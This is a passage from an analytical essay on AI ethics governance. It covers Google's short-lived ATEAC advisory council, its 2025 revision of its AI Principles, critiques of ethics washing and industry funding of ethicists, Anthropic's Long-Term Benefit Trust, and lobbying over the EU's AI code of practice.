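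This complaint is convincing, particularly because Google had a defence. The criteria it described to Bryson would explain the choice of James, who was outspoken, had long experience of government and held views that were rare inside the company. Many employees would have rejected this explanation, but they could at least have argued with it. Google published no such explanation, so employees had to guess its reasons, and many guessed that it was courting the Trump administration.

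Bryson also wrote that everyone, and especially the disadvantaged groups in whose name people had attacked the council, would be "less safe next month" than if it had met. This claim is harder to accept. The council would have spent one day on a facial recognition policy that Google could have left unchanged. Google's internal reviewers had already held back its general-purpose facial recognition service without outside help, and the company's *AI Principles 2021 progress update* still listed this among its "tough decisions". A good discussion might have improved the policy, but Bryson had no evidence that losing that discussion would make anyone less safe within a month.

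### Advice and principles after ATEAC

Google's later accounts of its decisions describe a mainly internal process. According to the summary *AI Principles review process*, any team could ask for advice on whether a project fitted the Principles. Reviewers assessed the likely benefits and harms, compared the project with earlier cases, and consulted internal experts on matters such as privacy and security. They then decided whether Google should go ahead, or passed the decision to a council of senior executives if it might affect several products. Google had a similar structure in December 2018, before it added ATEAC. Outside opinion could still reach reviewers informally, but the summary describes no role for an outside panel in the decision.

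Google also kept the power to rewrite the Principles that its reviewers applied. On 4 February 2025 it removed the entire section on applications it would not pursue, including pledges on weapons and surveillance that were less than seven years old, as Love, Solon and Alba (2025) reported in *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*. Google instead promised "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to keep its work in line with users' goals, social responsibility and widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

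Fortune (2025) reported that when AFP asked about the change, a Google spokesperson pointed to a blog post by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president. They argued that democracies should lead AI development and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together. They did not mention the old pledges, and US senator Ed Markey complained in his *Letter to Google on AI Principles revisions* that the closest they came was a vague commitment to pursue AI "responsibly".

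Their argument supports working with democratic governments on defence, but Google's 2018 Principles already allowed that, as long as Google did not build weapons. The 2025 revision removed that limit. International law and human rights remain as standards, but international law permits many weapons. Under the 2018 Principles, Google's reviewers should have refused a proposal for an AI system to guide missiles. Since 2025 they have been free to approve one if they consider the oversight appropriate.

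## The criticism of ethics bodies tied to industry, and the replies

Google could drop its council in 2019 and its weapons pledges in 2025 because neither was binding. Critics suspect that companies like such arrangements for this reason. In 2019 Metzinger told university leaders in Paris that people "organise and cultivate ethical debates in order to delay, postpone, avoid" regulation, as Times Higher Education reported. He called this ethics washing and blamed corporations that hoped to profit from AI. Klöver and Fanta explained that companies benefit from a longer debate because it delays laws that would disrupt their business models.

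Among other targets, Metzinger criticised a new centre for AI ethics at the Technical University of Munich, to which Facebook had given $7.5 million. Its head, Christoph Lütge, replied that the centre had no obligation to Facebook and that, whatever a company's motives, "what counts for ethics is the outcome". Judging by outcomes is reasonable because outsiders can seldom establish motives. But it does not automatically favour the companies, because the outcomes include any delay or weakening of laws.

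### Bluewashing and ethics lobbying

Seven weeks after Google dissolved ATEAC, Floridi (2019), in *Translating Principles into Practices of Digital Ethics*, published his own list of abuses. He disclosed in a footnote that he had belonged to ATEAC and still belonged to the expert group. He named five:

- ethics shopping, or choosing from the many published codes whichever principles justify what one already does
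- ethics bluewashing, or making misleading claims or taking superficial measures in order to look more ethical than one is
- ethics lobbying, or using ethics to delay, revise, replace or avoid good and necessary legislation
- ethics dumping, or doing research abroad that would be unacceptable at home and importing the results, such as a face recognition system trained where data protection is weak
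- ethics shirking, or doing less ethical work in places where it seems to bring less return

Metzinger's charge is closest to ethics lobbying. People use "ethics washing" for both ethics lobbying and bluewashing, but the two accusations require different evidence. A critic who alleges bluewashing has to compare a company's claims with its conduct, while one who alleges ethics lobbying has to find an effect on the law.

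Floridi's account of bluewashing fits ATEAC uncomfortably well. He listed setting up advisory groups that "may be powerless or insufficiently critical" as one method, and Google gave ATEAC no powers. Nobody can know whether its members would have been critical enough, although Floridi and Bryson both criticised Google in public within days. His definition also requires an intention to look better than one is, and Google never explained its intentions fully enough to show whether it had that one.

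Floridi was less convincing on remedies. He recommended countering ethics lobbying with good laws, effective enforcement and public exposure. He thought exposure might be more credible as part of a code of conduct for the whole technology industry, but such a code would itself be a form of self-regulation, which is what ethics lobbying abuses.

Metzinger's charge of delay matters more for the expert group, since the Commission was then deciding whether to legislate. The dates give the charge little support. The Commission asked the group for advice on regulation from the start, published its White Paper ten months after the Guidelines, and proposed the AI Act two years after them. Nobody can know how soon it would have acted without the group. The clearest sign of delay is the pause Pachl described in the group's discussion of laws, but the resulting delay was probably months, not years.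 Several of the Guidelines' requirements also became legal duties in the Act, which suggests that the group's work helped prepare for legislation.

Companies' behaviour once a law was in prospect is harder to interpret. In *Talking Past Each Other?*, Evers compared what Google, Microsoft and the Commission published about ethical AI between 2017 and June 2023. She found that they largely shared assumptions and language while nothing was binding, and that the prospect of binding law then brought out their real differences. She studied only two companies and did not claim that the AI Act alone caused the change. Her finding supports Metzinger's suspicion that companies agreed to ethical principles because doing so required little of them, but their agreement did not stop the Commission from proposing a law.

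A different criticism has better support. In *How empty is Trustworthy AI?*, Stamboliev and Christiaens (2024) argue that "trustworthy AI" worked as an "empty signifier", a phrase left open enough for lawyers, ethicists and industry to unite behind it. They credit the exercise with helping to build a coalition for regulation, but find that the Guidelines put industry's demands above ethics. Together with the removal of the red lines, this suggests that industry diluted the group's advice more than it delayed the law. Floridi's definition of ethics lobbying covers dilution as well as delay, so a defence against the charge of delay does not rule out ethics lobbying.

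These criticisms don't make ethical advice worthless in itself. Van Maanen (2022), in *AI Ethics, Ethics Washing, and the Need to Politicize Data Ethics*, notes that some academics want to replace ethics with other tools because companies misuse it, while others warn against turning criticism of ethics washing into criticism of ethics.

### What a stronger board would need

After ATEAC collapsed, MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council* collected advice from 14 people who worked on technology and ethics. Rashida Richardson of the AI Now Institute wanted companies to publish their criteria for choosing members and to state what the board was for. Patrick Lin, a philosopher, wanted trained ethicists at the core of such a council. He compared ATEAC, with its one philosopher, to a council on AI law with one lawyer. Irina Raicu of Santa Clara University thought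 four meetings a year were too few to affect products that companies develop quickly. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, wanted Google to pay the communities most at risk to review its products.

The expert group shows the limits of some of these proposals. The Commission published criteria, but one member still complained that he did not know them. General criteria such as expertise and balance would not have explained to Google's employees why the company picked James over another conservative. Trained ethicists also don't necessarily agree with each other, and Floridi and Metzinger disagreed about long-term risks. More ethicists would have improved the group's arguments, but it would still have needed a way to settle disagreements.

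The most demanding proposal came from Sam Gregory of the human rights organisation Witness, who wanted the board to have authority to reject projects and to base its decisions on international human rights law. In that case, he added, nobody with a record of discrimination should sit on it. This rule would have given Google a principle for leaving James out, which it lacked when it appointed her. But the board's new authority would also have raised the stakes of every appointment. The employees objected to James on a panel that could only advise, and they would have had far more reason to object if she could have helped to block or approve a product.

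Others doubted that any design for such a panel would work. The writer Adam Greenfield could not imagine a panel's advice "standing in the way of what the market demands". Meg Leta Jones of Georgetown University preferred antagonism from outside to "friendly in-house partnerships". Google gave up Project Maven and held back a facial recognition service, which does not fully fit Greenfield's pessimism about companies. But no outside panel caused either decision, and the staff revolt over Maven supports Jones's view.

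Two later bodies have had powers that ATEAC lacked. Facebook set up its Oversight Board in 2020 to review its decisions on individual posts. Facebook agreed to carry out these rulings unless doing so would break the law, but kept the right to reject the Board's broader policy recommendations. The Board could therefore order Facebook to restore a post but not to redesign the system that decides which posts people see.

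Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, has gone further with its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust elects four of the company's seven directors, according to loops (2026) in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong. It does not review products. Management can ignore an adviser such as ATEAC, but it answers to the board, so a body that chooses most of the directors can in principle replace managers who ignore it.

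The trust also shows the limits of formal power. In October 2026 it had filled only three of its four seats, so its directors were half of the six then serving, and the company's rules let the chief executive break a tie. The trustees choose their own successors, and the agreement that governs the trust is not public. Under the structure planned for Anthropic's stock market listing, the board's nominating committee can also refuse the trust's choice for one of the four seats and put the matter to a vote of employees, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic上市在即* (2026). Richardson's demand for published criteria and responsibilities therefore applies to a powerful body as much as to a weak one, because the public can see who the trustees are but not all the terms on which they could act or be overruled.

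### Funding and conflicts of interest

Critics also ask who pays the advisers. Williams (2019), in *How Big Tech funds the debate on AI ethics*, used freedom of information law to show that Oxford received at least £17 million from Google over five years. Much of this went to technical research, so the total is little evidence of Floridi's own ties to industry. But Google and Microsoft funded his laboratory, and EUobserver reported that he declared direct funding from Google and Facebook for a paper on AI principles published while he was on the expert group. Clarke, Williams and Swindels (2021), in *How Google quietly funds Europe's leading tech policy institutes*, also listed Google's subsidiary DeepMind, the Chinese company Tencent and the Japanese company Fujitsu among his funders.

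The charge of failing to disclose funding is against two of Floridi's Oxford colleagues, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt. Williams found two of their papers on algorithmic accountability that did not acknowledge money from DeepMind. The Oxford Internet Institute replied that the two researchers had recently written other papers that did acknowledge it, criticised the industry and called for stricter regulation. Williams did not accuse Floridi of hiding anything.

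Floridi told EUobserver that he did all his research and advisory work "with full academic freedom and without influence from funders". His public positions partly support this. He criticised Google publicly while he sat on its council, and he later argued for binding law. His position on where Google should remove links was close to the company's, but he had his own reasons for it.

This reply does not answer an argument made by Mohamed Abdalla of the University of Toronto. He accepts that money "does not necessarily change someone's viewpoint", but argues that academics who are critical of big technology companies are less likely to apply for their funding, so the views of those who do apply become over-represented in universities and policymaking. The debate would therefore favour the funders even if every funded researcher were honest.

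An episode Williams describes shows how hard it is to tell selection from influence. In January 2017 Floridi, Wachter and Mittelstadt published an article arguing that European data law gave people no right to an explanation of automated decisions. Google then gave them a grant for work on the debate about auditing such decisions, and the institute said the grant had paid for an internal workshop at the company. This grant cannot have influenced the article, which came first. Google may have liked the article's conclusion or simply wanted experts on the subject. The conclusion also did not clearly favour Google, because supporters of a right to an explanation can cite its absence as a reason to legislate.

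Money can also affect which questions researchers ask. Tommaso Valletti, formerly the Commission's chief competition economist, made this point to Clarke and her colleagues. An anonymous academic told them that companies amplify the criticism "they can structurally live with". The institute's director, Victoria Nash, replied that many of its academics were among the strongest critics of technology firms. Her reply answers the claim that Google silences criticism, but doesn't address whether it encourages some kinds more than others.

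Some critics of industry influence have also taken money from companies. The Campaign for Accountability, an American group, claimed in 2017 to have found 329 papers on policy questions of interest to Google that the company had supported in some way. It later emerged that the group had received money from Oracle, which was fighting Google in court, though this does not make the count wrong. Access Now, which pressed for red lines inside the expert group, took money from technology companies and still criticised industry. Both cases suggest that funding is a reason to examine an argument closely, but not to reject it.

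The Commission made such scrutiny harder. The experts it appointed in a personal capacity had to act independently and have no conflicts of interest, but it refused a request to release their declarations of interests because these contained personal data. EUobserver found that at least nine of the group's academics and civil society representatives worked at institutions with funding ties to big technology companies. Without the declarations, nobody outside the Commission could check what the experts had disclosed or whether the Commission had looked into their answers. The Commission could have withheld private details such as home addresses and still published the names of funders.

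### Floridi's verdict in 2021

In November 2021, in *The End of an Era*, Floridi gave up on self-regulation as a strategy. He cited ATEAC, which he called "blatantly ill-conceived", and the Cambridge Analytica scandal as evidence that self-regulation had been ineffective. He blamed companies' top executives, who had been reluctant or unable to change deeply rooted behaviour, rather than a shortage of resources. He wrote that the hundreds of codes on AI had shown self-regulation "in all its embarrassing vacuity". He dismissed Facebook's Oversight Board as an anachronism because legislation had caught up with the industry or soon would. He argued that companies had declined society's invitation to regulate themselves, so the law would have to force them.

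Floridi still thought self-regulation had been worth trying, and that soft ethics remained useful where law was absent, unclear, or sound but insufficient. He also defended the expert group, saying that it had included industrial partners, had provided the ethical framework for the AI Act, and was "not a collaboration to regret".

Companies and their lobbying associations held half the seats on the expert group, while Google's council had one business executive among its eight members. By membership alone, the expert group was more exposed to industry, so Floridi cannot defend the distinction between the two bodies by saying that one was free of industry and the other was not.

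The distinction between the two bodies is more convincing if it is about what happened to their advice. Google could discard ATEAC's advice, and nobody else had to act on it. The Commission could also ignore its experts, and Metzinger complained that it often did, but it could turn their advice into a bill that an elected parliament then amended. This is how a ban on citizen scoring could become law after industry had kept it out of the Guidelines.

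This argument supports the decision to set up such a group but not the way the Commission filled it. A panel with fewer companies could have contributed to the same legislative process, and might have kept its red lines. Floridi's claim that the group provided the Act's ethical framework also overstates its influence, as does his earlier claim that the proposal adopted the group's guidelines. If law has to replace self-regulation because executives will not restrain themselves, there is equal reason to distrust their influence over the drafting of that law.

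### The 2025 dispute over the EU's code of practice

The argument continued after the AI Act because legislators left much of the detail to others. For general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, the Act provides for a code of practice that explains how companies can meet their duties. In September 2024 the Commission appointed 13 experts to draft it, with comments from about 1,000 participants. The code is voluntary, but this arrangement is firmer than Google's principles because a company that rejects the code must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it complies.

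In April 2025 two campaign groups accused the Commission of favouring the companies. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, written with LobbyControl, model developers had their own workshops with the chairs of the drafting groups. Other participants had to submit questions in advance through an online tool and could respond in meetings only with votes and emojis. Civil society organisations got their own workshop after the third draft, when the organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible. Google had complained to the Commission that other participants heavily outnumbered developers.

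Kroet (2025) reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that a Commission spokesperson denied any "structural favouring" and said everyone had the same opportunity to take part through the same channels. This is hard to reconcile with workshops open only to developers. A better defence would have been that the companies had technical knowledge the drafters needed, but that would not have explained why, according to the campaigners' sources, other participants never received the minutes.

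The campaigners' best evidence of influence concerns discrimination. Google and Microsoft argued, in identical wording, that "large-scale, illegal discrimination" should move from the risks that developers must assess to an optional list, and the drafters made that change in the third draft. They may have had their own reasons, so this does not prove that lobbying caused the change, but the public record contains no evidence this specific about the Guidelines. Civil society participants protested in a letter to the Commission, 5Rights Foundation's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), that the draft had also made protections against child sexual abuse material voluntary.

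Companies could also threaten not to sign. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) argued that some in the EU had come to measure the code's success by whether large companies signed it, and that this gave those companies a reason to hold out for weaker terms. Metzinger had described a similar threat by industry members of the expert group. The Commission was in a stronger position in 2025, because it could make the code generally valid without the companies' consent. It approved the code in August, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft signed, according to EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice*.

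Conflicts of interest came up again. The Commission had hired two consultancies and a think tank, the Centre for European Policy Studies, to support the drafting. The campaigners complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, that both consultancies had commercial ties to AI developers, as Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the campaigners that such ties were not automatically a conflict of interest, but that it was important to know whether the contractors had declared them. Outsiders had been unable to find out whether members of the expert group had declared theirs.

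Since then the dispute has spread to other parts of the Commission's AI policy. In September 2026 the Ombudsman opened an inquiry into the Commission's choice of Jim Hagemann Snabe, chair of Siemens's supervisory board, as its envoy on AI (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment*, 2026). In November she asked the Commission to make the development of technical standards for AI more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Companies often rely on such standards to show that they comply with EU law, so the people who write them help decide what the law requires in practice.

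Civil society participants in the code faced much the same choice as Floridi had with ATEAC. One told the campaigners that staying let others "rubber stamp" the process, but that the minimum protections might fall further if they left. Reporters Without Borders walked out, while others stayed.

Herzog, Hoijtink and colleagues, in *When There's no Fun in Funding*, reject the argument that an ethicist should accept a role because someone worse might take it, since they think it could justify taking part in almost anything. They also argue that an individual may be unable to see ethics washing from the inside, because a company can fund a post before the public learns of the problem it is meant to distract from. They want academics to agree on limits together, so that anyone who refuses knows that colleagues will refuse too. ATEAC's members could not have done this before Google announced the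 council, because Floridi, at least, did not know who the others were. They could have asked, which is what Ellen Pao, founder of the diversity organisation Project Include, advised prospective members to do in April 2019. She added that asking can also change who gets invited.
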